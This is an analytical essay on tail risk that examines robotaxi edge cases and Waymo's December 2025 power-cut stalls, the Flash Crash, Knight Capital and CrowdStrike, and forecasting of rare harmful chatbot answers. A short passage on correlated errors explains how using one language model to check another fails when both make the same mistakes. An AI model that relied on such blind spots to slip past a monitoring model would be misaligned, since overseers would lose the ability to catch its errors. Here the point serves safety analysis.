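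The essay defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, regardless of its severity or how common it is on the road. A winter coat is an edge case for a system trained in summer. An edge case can also be a new combination of ordinary things, such as a person and a stop sign. A person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may be about to cross, so the car should wait and then go. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round.

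Koopman goes further and says that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by the car means it has met an edge case "by definition". This makes it almost impossible to test the claim that edge cases are the central safety problem, because every driving error counts as evidence for it. The definition also obscures the difference between failing in rare situations and failing to learn from common ones. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. School buses are a common sight, so collecting more rare situations would not fix this kind of failure.

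Koopman uses the Powerball lottery to explain why rare data matters. Someone who studied the results of a million tickets would probably never see a million-dollar prize or the jackpot, although people care about these outcomes most. Severe car crashes are also rare and important, but harmful. A ticket has a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot, and Koopman calculates that the risk of death in a mile of driving is about the same as the chance of winning the jackpot with three tickets, or one death per 97 million miles.

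The lottery comparison is about the size of outcomes. Every ticket is an equally ordinary input, and only the result is rare. Similarly, a familiar left turn can be harmless nearly every time and deadly once. In the next paragraphs, however, Koopman says that edge cases have a "heavy tail" or "long tail" because there are huge numbers of rare events, whose combined risk is too large to ignore. This is a long tail of inputs, so Koopman uses "tail" for both outcomes and inputs without noting the change.

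Koopman's essay separates frequency from severity, the two quantities that matter for risk, but it doesn't distinguish the long tail of rare inputs from the fat tail of harm. It says that "risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems" and that a car must handle a rare event if it could be severe. It also says that a potentially severe failure is a safety issue even when nobody gets hurt, because such failures are more likely to hurt someone as the fleet grows. These claims are correct and don't depend on rare events being worse than common ones.

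The lottery is also misleading because its prizes vary much more in size than the harm in car crashes does. A jackpot can be a million times larger than a $100 prize, and it grows until somebody wins it.

### How much harm one crash does

In the United States, a fatal road crash kills about 1.1 people on average, because the great majority kill exactly one. The average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and most vehicles carry only a few people. A car that forced a full coach off a bridge might kill dozens, which is close to the most one car could kill in ordinary traffic.

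Liu and Feng's preprint reports that American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles and that one death occurs per 100 million miles, or roughly 190 crashes for every death.

Driving data does contain a fat tail, in how far vehicles depart from their predicted acceleration or braking. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that large departures from their predictions followed a power law. Averaged over their data sets, departures of more than five standard deviations were about 70,000 times as common as a normal distribution would imply.

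Chen and colleagues describe harsh braking and aggressive acceleration as "high-consequence events". But hard braking often prevents a crash, so the size of a manoeuvre is a poor measure of harm. Tyre grip also limits how hard a car can brake, so the power law for manoeuvre sizes has to end somewhere. When the researchers put the fatter tail of manoeuvres into a traffic simulator, the simulated crash rates were close to real ones. Extreme manoeuvres therefore help explain how often cars crash, but they aren't evidence that some crashes are enormously worse than others.

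The largest record of driverless crashes comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. The table compares Waymo's crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
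|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The categories overlap, since a crash that kills someone also counts as an injury crash. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Such contact usually leaves dents and scratches.

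The reduction is largest for the worst crashes, the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliar situations were turning minor failures into severe ones. The percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because 3 is a small count, the long-run average for that distance is uncertain. A Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its own error bars, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is about 85 per cent below the human figure.

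Outside researchers also find fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of all the reported crashes definitely or possibly met that standard, and the total included some crashes with a human driver on board. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often, while other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often.

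The two sets of results differ most in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a 35 per cent reduction there, against 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result among those three cities. The studies cover different periods and different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which matters because dense districts have more crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often looks solid, but the size of the reduction depends on these choices.

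None of these figures would show a fat tail if there were one, because the federal reports on which Waymo bases its counts record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt. A crash with one death would be recorded the same way as a crash with ten. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible loss data on both frequency and severity. The argument that harm is limited therefore rests mainly on how many people a crash can hurt, and the robotaxi record is consistent with that argument.

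Waymo's record is harder to reconcile with the more pessimistic of Koopman's two examples. Its cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, close to the talk's target of one critical mishap per 100 million. They reached that rate after driving far fewer than 460 billion miles. Perhaps fixes generalise well, or common faults cause more of the danger than they do in the example.

Another explanation, from Koopman's essay, is that people handle many of the surprises. When a robotaxi is uncertain, for instance about the colour of a traffic light, it can request help from a remote assistant. The crash rates therefore measure the combined performance of the computer and its human helpers. This works only if the car detects that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and makes the right decision. Detecting the need for help may be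 the hardest of these to guarantee, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

The record also covers a limited range of conditions. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and the cities get little snow. As Koopman points out, more cars in more cities will meet more edge cases. If the crash rate per mile stays the same, ten times the driving brings ten times as many crashes of about the same severity.

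### Bounded harms that add up

The total harm from road crashes can be large even when the harm from each crash is limited. In the mid-2010s RAND, a research organisation, estimated that American road crashes caused roughly 32,000 deaths and more than two million injuries a year, with economic and social costs of over $800 billion. That is close to the trillion dollars in share value that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to the Flash Crash. The road losses were permanent and recurred every year, though no single crash mattered on a national scale.

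Koopman's numbers give a similar result. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If self-driving cars drove all of those miles and met one unsafe surprise per million miles, they would meet 3.2 million a year. If one surprise in 100 killed one person, 32,000 people would die each year. If the failures were independent, the standard deviation of annual deaths would be only about 180, so the toll would hardly change from year to year.

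In that world, engineers could have urgent reasons to work on rare situations. If unfamiliar situations caused half of the deaths, a method that handled 90 per cent of those situations would save about 14,400 lives a year. This benefit comes from the number of failures prevented and doesn't depend on any extreme event. Waymo makes a similar case for its cars. It announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming one injured person for each of the 841 injury crashes that its cars avoided relative to the human benchmark.

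Koopman argues that companies can miss some edge cases as long as they catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. Koopman thinks reaching that point will take at least a decade, if they can reach it at all.

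## A power cut that stopped many robotaxis at once

The number of robotaxi failures stays steady from year to year only if the cars fail independently. On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco failed at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped at them, some with their hazard lights flashing and some in the middle of intersections.

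According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's public account of the day, the company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A single car could handle this edge case, but trouble arose because so many cars met it at the same time.

### From noon to midnight

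The most detailed accounts come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines both accounts.

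| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| about 3:00 pm | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, and it starts returning some cars to the depot |
| about 5:00 pm | Requests for remote confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
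| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that the commission counts, meaning that the car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

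Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times during the power cut, an average of just under two stops per car. KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both wrote incorrectly that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, because the count also includes cars waiting in traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles.

### Why the requests piled up

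Before crossing at a dark traffic light, a Waymo car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. In a letter published by Senator Ed Markey's office (2026), Waymo explains that its assistants work as a shared pool, with each one answering a request from any car, normally within seconds, and then becoming available for the next. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

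This is enough when the cars need help at different times. If the same 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over a year, the fleet would have met about 19 dark signals a day, or one every 75 minutes, and the assistants would hardly have noticed. Waymo sets its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. These factors are enough to plan for ordinary demand but not to predict a substation fire.

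An invented example shows how suddenly such a pool can fall behind. Suppose that 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so that they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises the number to 160, the queue grows by 20 requests a minute. After 15 minutes it holds 300 requests, and a new one waits a little over two minutes, long enough to count as a stop under the commission's definition. No single request has become any harder to answer. (The queue can't grow forever, since a waiting car has no new intersection to ask about.)

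Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked during smaller outages. The requests were safe with a small fleet but became a problem with a large one, even though each car drove as well as before.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised another possible cause. The outage had also disrupted cellular networks, so the cars might have lost contact with their assistants. In its later filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. In the letter to Markey, the company says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, but this would not help a car that was still connected and waiting in a queue. Waymo's explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but the company has an interest in the matter, and it doesn't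 give the number of requests or the length of the delays in its filing.

### A thousand cars with the same average

A *common cause* is one condition that makes many copies or parts of a system fail at the same time. The power cut gave hundreds of Waymo cars running the same software the same problem, and the cars all sent their requests to the same pool of assistants. Either one alone would have done less damage. Dark traffic signals scattered across the country would not have overwhelmed the pool, and if every car had had its own assistant, each would have waited only a few seconds.

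In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, an average of one car fails per day. If the cars fail independently, the daily count closely follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of ten or more failures in a day is about one in ten million, or one such day in roughly 25,000 years. If the cars instead always fail together, on one day in a thousand, each car is still as reliable as before.

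| | Independent failures | All cars fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 32 |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, but even a rare common cause can matter a lot. Suppose the cars normally fail independently, but once in ten years a power cut stops half of them. The average rises only from 1 failure a day to 1.14, but a day with ten or more failures now happens once in ten years instead of once in 25,000 years. Someone who tracked only the average could easily miss this change.

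Common cause is therefore a linking premise. An input that is rare for each car, and nearly harmless when one car meets it, can lead to a much larger loss when many cars meet it at once. We can check this premise by looking for the software, staff, networks and power supplies that the cars share.

### The recorded harm

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Besides delaying the ambulance, Waymo cars obstructed firefighters at the substation and at a second fire near Grant Avenue. The city's filing lists no deaths or injuries from the stalled cars, but it has no information on what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

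These figures are probably too low, because city staff were busy with the emergency and did not record every stalled car. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city counts at least four such incidents. The city also concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, which would have disrupted traffic anyway.

Waymo's hotline for first responders was another shared resource, and it failed too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

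The power cut also made each stalled car potentially more harmful. The city's 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, 43 per cent more than average, and the fire department received 58 per cent more than average. With more ambulances and fire engines on the road, a stalled car was more likely to block one. Because the power cut raised both the number of failures and the likely harm from each, multiplying the usual number of failures by the usual harm per failure would underestimate the total harm on such a day.

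A single car can do serious harm even when no common cause affects the rest of the fleet. On 1 March 2026, one Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, KQED reported. The power cut created many more opportunities for the same kind of accident.

However, the total harm cannot exceed the number of cars multiplied by the most harm one car can do. If each of the 829 cars had caused one death, which is far worse than what happened, the loss at $10 million per death would be $8.3 billion, less than 1 per cent of the Flash Crash's trillion dollars. A common cause makes large losses more likely, but it does not by itself produce a fat tail. Even if the sizes of power cuts have a fat tail, the number of stalled cars cannot grow once the whole fleet has stopped.

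The limit on harm can rise, though, because Waymo's fleet is growing and the harm per car depends on the emergency. SFMTA worries about an earthquake followed by fires, when a stalled car might block an evacuation route, not just a bus.

### New instructions and new rules

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. The company's director of product management said that cars at dark traffic signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

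The first change removes most of the queue, but it also removes a safety check. Waymo says that its cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident. If every crossing carried the same independent risk, that record would make it unlikely that the rate was above about one incident in 2,300 crossings. But remote assistants confirmed some of those crossings, so the record is weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation.

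At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives could not say how many extra staff they had hired for surges. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies should plan for enough assistants to handle a power cut and prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. Waymo had called the outage a novel challenge. The city replied that widespread outages and earthquakes will happen, whether "framed as 'long tail events,' 'edge cases,' or 'novel challenges'". The city had trouble with the hotline as early as June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

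State rules also changed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, a requirement from a 2024 law that predates the outage. When local officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The department can also restrict the size of a company's fleet, which limits how many cars can fail together. In October, Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reported a further rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

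A fix for dark signals does not cover other conditions that affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks show, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Nobody was hurt. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Rules about clearing emergency zones and answering the phone are more general because they limit the damage whatever stopped the cars.

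### Different models with the same mistakes

Waymo's cars share their software, so we would expect them to respond alike, but AI systems from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even across companies.

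*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, with mistakes becoming more alike as models became more capable. This matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent. If they always err on the same questions, both are wrong on 10 per cent, and the second model catches none of the first's mistakes.

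Shared errors cause a large loss at a particular moment only if many systems face the same input at once, as the robotaxis did when the power cut left traffic signals dark. These studies do not measure how much harm a wrong answer does. Kim and colleagues also looked at hiring, where harm can build up without a sudden event. If one employer's model wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere, but if every employer's model makes the same mistake, they may not get an interview anywhere.

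## Market crashes set off by ordinary orders

A dark traffic signal is an unusual input for a robotaxi, but two well-known failures in American financial markets began with the most common input a trading system receives, an order to buy or sell. One was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the first "long tail event" that Hendrycks and colleagues mention in their agenda. In the other, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes one morning in 2012.

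### Twenty minutes of selling

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures markets, jointly investigated the Flash Crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The European debt crisis had unsettled traders all day, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had already dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

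The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. These firms trade enormous numbers of contracts but rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon resold them, often to one another. Every resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

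Invented figures show how this loop can grow out of control. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands h times over the next minute, and that the algorithm sells another 0.09 × h contracts in response. If h is 5, one sale leads to 0.45 further sales, those lead to about 0.2 more, and the total, including the first sale, comes to about 1.8. If h is 10, the total is 10. If h is above about 11, the selling keeps growing until the algorithm runs out of contracts or something stops it.

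In one 14-second period after 2:45 pm, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

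By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and some of those firms left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers posted far from the real price because a rule required them to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

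The sale was large but not unprecedented. It made up about 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day. No trader had changed its position by as much in one day since the start of the year, but the previous 12 months had included two sales at least as large, one of them by the same company. For that earlier sale, the company used several methods, some of which took price and time into account, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed, widely identified as the seller, said the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

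*The Flash Crash*, a study of E-Mini trading records, found that high-frequency traders, too, traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the regulators' account, in which the harm came from the combination of a familiar trading habit and the algorithm's volume rule.

### How much of the trillion dollars was lost

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the crash wiped out a trillion dollars of share value, but they don't mention that most of the value came back. CNNMoney (2010) more carefully described the crash as "briefly erasing" it. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a speech that the broad indexes recovered almost entirely within 90 seconds, and called the episode the worst decline and reversal since 1929 (Schapiro 2010, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*). Most individual shares had returned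 to normal prices by about 3 pm.

The main indexes were already down more than 4 per cent before the plunge and closed down about 3 per cent. An investor who held a typical fund all afternoon was slightly better off at the close than just before the crash.

The lasting losses fell mostly on people who sold before prices recovered. Traders exchanged about $56 billion of shares between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. Even if all $56 billion had sold at a 10 per cent discount, the sellers would have lost only about $6 billion, which the buyers would have gained. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price.

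Schapiro gave a smaller figure for individual investors. The fall triggered more than $2 billion of their stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops below a chosen level. As an illustration, she said that if each sale took place 10 per cent below the closing price, these investors lost over $200 million. In an interview with Marketplace (2011), she acknowledged that many investors had sold at unreasonably low prices and that the exchanges had not cancelled their trades.

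At the $10 million per death assumed earlier for stop signs, $200 million corresponds to 20 deaths, not 100,000. The crash may also have had indirect costs. Schapiro noted that investors had withdrawn money from share funds every week since, although they may have had other reasons. The Flash Crash was an extreme movement in prices, but it is weak evidence of an extreme lasting loss.

### 212 orders at Knight Capital

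Knight's loss was permanent. The firm's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The router had an old feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

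In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same kind of order started Power Peg, which kept trading long after it had filled the order. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there too. The old code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and would have to buy back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in 74 companies. *Knight Capital's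 software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the final trading loss as $461.1 million, plus a $143 million charge for the damage to Knight's brand and competitive position.

A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* attributes Knight Capital's losses to a test program that generated random orders and was accidentally connected to the real market. International Business Times reported a similar early guess by the data firm Nanex, that Knight had released its own testing software by mistake. Within weeks, press reports were blaming a reactivated old system, as Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* noted. The difference matters because random test orders would be a strange input for a live market, whereas the SEC found that real customers had sent ordinary orders. The commenter also calls the episode "the end of Knight Capital", but Knight survived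 for another 11 months and then combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Wentworth's complaint about fixing problems one at a time fits this case. An automatic limit on losses might have stopped both events early, without Knight having to foresee either fault.

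### An update to 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on all their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released an update "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20, which made the software read memory outside the permitted range and crashed the computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

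The update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The same faulty update on a single laptop would have lost one person a morning's work, but the effects were wide because many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike. It took until 29 July to get about 99 per cent of the affected software back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

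### Multiplication and feedback

In both the Knight and CrowdStrike failures, the total harm was a smaller harm multiplied many times. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, and CrowdStrike's update did moderate damage to each of millions of machines. The possible loss was enormous in both cases, but someone who knew the speed of Knight's router or the number of computers running CrowdStrike's software could have estimated it beforehand.

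Feedback is harder to predict because events that start the same way can end up very different in size. Suppose each forced sale lowers the price enough to trigger r more forced sales on average. The table assumes that the number each sale triggers follows a Poisson distribution.

| Further sales triggered by each sale (r) | Average total | Chance of more than 100 sales | Chance of more than 1,000 |
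|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than 1 in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 58 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 in 13 | 1 in 40 |

Every chain in the table starts with an identical sale. At r = 1, the total has a Pareto-like tail with an exponent of 0.5, fatter than the tail Newman estimated for wars. (In a real market, the chain must end when nobody is left to sell.) Feedback can therefore produce a fat tail of losses from only one kind of input.

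Perrier applies a similar idea to AI. In Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a system has a parameter α that varies at random. It might stand for computing power, for example, or for the strength of attacks on the system. The system does no harm while α stays below a threshold α_c. Once α crosses it, the system settles into a new state x, and the loss is x to the power p. Perrier considers two ways in which the new state could depend on the distance past the threshold:

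x ∝ (α − α_c)^(−m) or x ∝ (α − α_c)^m

In the first version, the loss grows without limit as α approaches the threshold from above. If α can land anywhere near the threshold, the loss has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1/(m × p). If m and p are both 1, and α is equally likely to land any distance from 0 to 1 past the threshold after a crossing, then one crossing in 1,000 does more than 1,000 units of harm, and the mean is infinite. But this fat tail follows directly from the assumption that the loss is unlimited at the threshold. That assumption also oddly implies that a system does the most damage when it barely crosses the threshold, and that pushing it further reduces the damage.

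In the second version, the loss starts at zero and grows with distance. Perrier's example is of this type, with m = 1/2. If p is 1, going 100 times as far past the threshold causes only 10 times the harm. The loss then has a fat tail only if α has one, and a tail exponent of 1.5 for α would give the loss an exponent of 3.

Keeping α away from the threshold prevents extreme losses, since no loss happens without a crossing. But Perrier goes too far in concluding that limiting the chance of an extreme loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold, because an extreme loss can be much less likely than a crossing. In the example with unlimited losses, a 1 in 100 chance of crossing gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing more than 1,000 units.

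The model describes conditions under which an ordinary fluctuation could lead to extreme harm. It contains no data, and Perrier leaves open what α would be in a real AI system. Finding out whether any AI system meets those conditions would require measurement.

### Limits on the size of a loss

A better classifier of rare inputs would not have helped in any of these cases. The fund's algorithm correctly measured the trading volume, and Knight's router correctly read its customers' orders. Simple limits would have made the losses much smaller.

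Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. At that morning's average pace, the account gained about $2.5 million in positions every second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000, or around $10 million if the stop had taken a full minute.

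Knight relied on people instead. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

A staged release, which sends a change to a few machines first, limits severity in a similar way. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging did not protect Knight, which copied its new code to a few servers at a time over several days, because the orders that would use the code all began on 1 August. The firm would have done better to send a single real order through each server and check the result.

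Circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, are the usual remedy for feedback. The five-second pause in Chicago worked well on 6 May, but the market-wide breakers did not trigger because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any share in the programme that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. By May 2011, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC's Schapiro* (2011), the SEC had also approved rules to end stub quotes and required brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them.

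A pause can also make a crash worse. When trading firms' own systems paused on 6 May, this protected the firms, but they stopped buying while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A market-wide pause stops both buying and selling. Schapiro favoured studying a design that would block only trades outside a price range. She also saw a drawback, which is that traders would lose the time a full pause gives them to agree on a new price when a company has real news.

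Rules don't guarantee that a firm will install the limits. A rule requiring brokers to control their orders had applied to Knight for more than a year when its router failed. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under that rule.

### Ordinary orders in an unusual market

One could object that these inputs were ordinary only in isolation. Bart Chilton, a member of the futures commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that markets had been skittish all day. A large sale, a rule that ignored price and a shortage of buyers rarely occur together. Knight's router combined old and new code, probably for the first time, and CrowdStrike's software received a field it was not written to handle.

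This is true, and it matters for testing, because someone who tried the fund's algorithm only in busy markets with plenty of buyers would have learned little about how it behaved on 6 May. But if "input" means the complete state of the system, every input is rare. The exact combination of prices, orders and traders at 2:32 pm on a quiet Thursday never occurs again either, so rarity in this sense can't distinguish a crash from a normal day.

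Rarity also doesn't explain how large the loss was. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the mix of old and new code on its servers would have been just as rare, but the loss would have been thousands of times smaller. The rare states worth testing are those in which a system can act quickly, repeat its own mistakes or set off other systems. Engineers can look for these states without using an unusual order. Simulating a sale like the one the fund had already made, but in a market with few buyers, might well have exposed the fault in its volume rule.

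## Measuring rare harmful outputs of language models

The developer of a chatbot cannot test every possible prompt and answer, whereas Knight Capital could have checked all eight of its servers by sending one real order through each. People send language models billions of prompts a day, and the same prompt can produce different answers because a model generates each word partly at random. A harmful answer can be too rare to appear in any practical test and still reach users every day after release.

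Researchers who try to estimate such answers in advance write about "tails" and "tail risk", and they apply the words to three quantities:

- how rare a prompt is among the prompts people send
- how unlikely a harmful answer is to a given prompt
- how severe the answer is, meaning how much damage it does

Rare prompts and unlikely answers can cause the same number of failures. Suppose a model receives a billion prompts a day. If one in a million of them is a particular prompt that always gets a harmful answer, the model fails 1,000 times a day. It also fails about 1,000 times a day if it instead has a one in a million chance of answering any ordinary prompt harmfully. The developer can reproduce the first kind of failure by sending the prompt again, but repeating a prompt that led to the second kind will almost always get a harmless answer. These counts don't measure severity, so an insult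 and a workable plan for a poisoning each count as one failure.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask whether a developer who has tested a few hundred prompts without a failure can predict what will happen with a hundred times as many. A prompt that got a harmless answer still had some chance of getting a harmful one, and they call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A developer can use these probabilities to see which prompts came closest to getting a harmful answer, even if none did.

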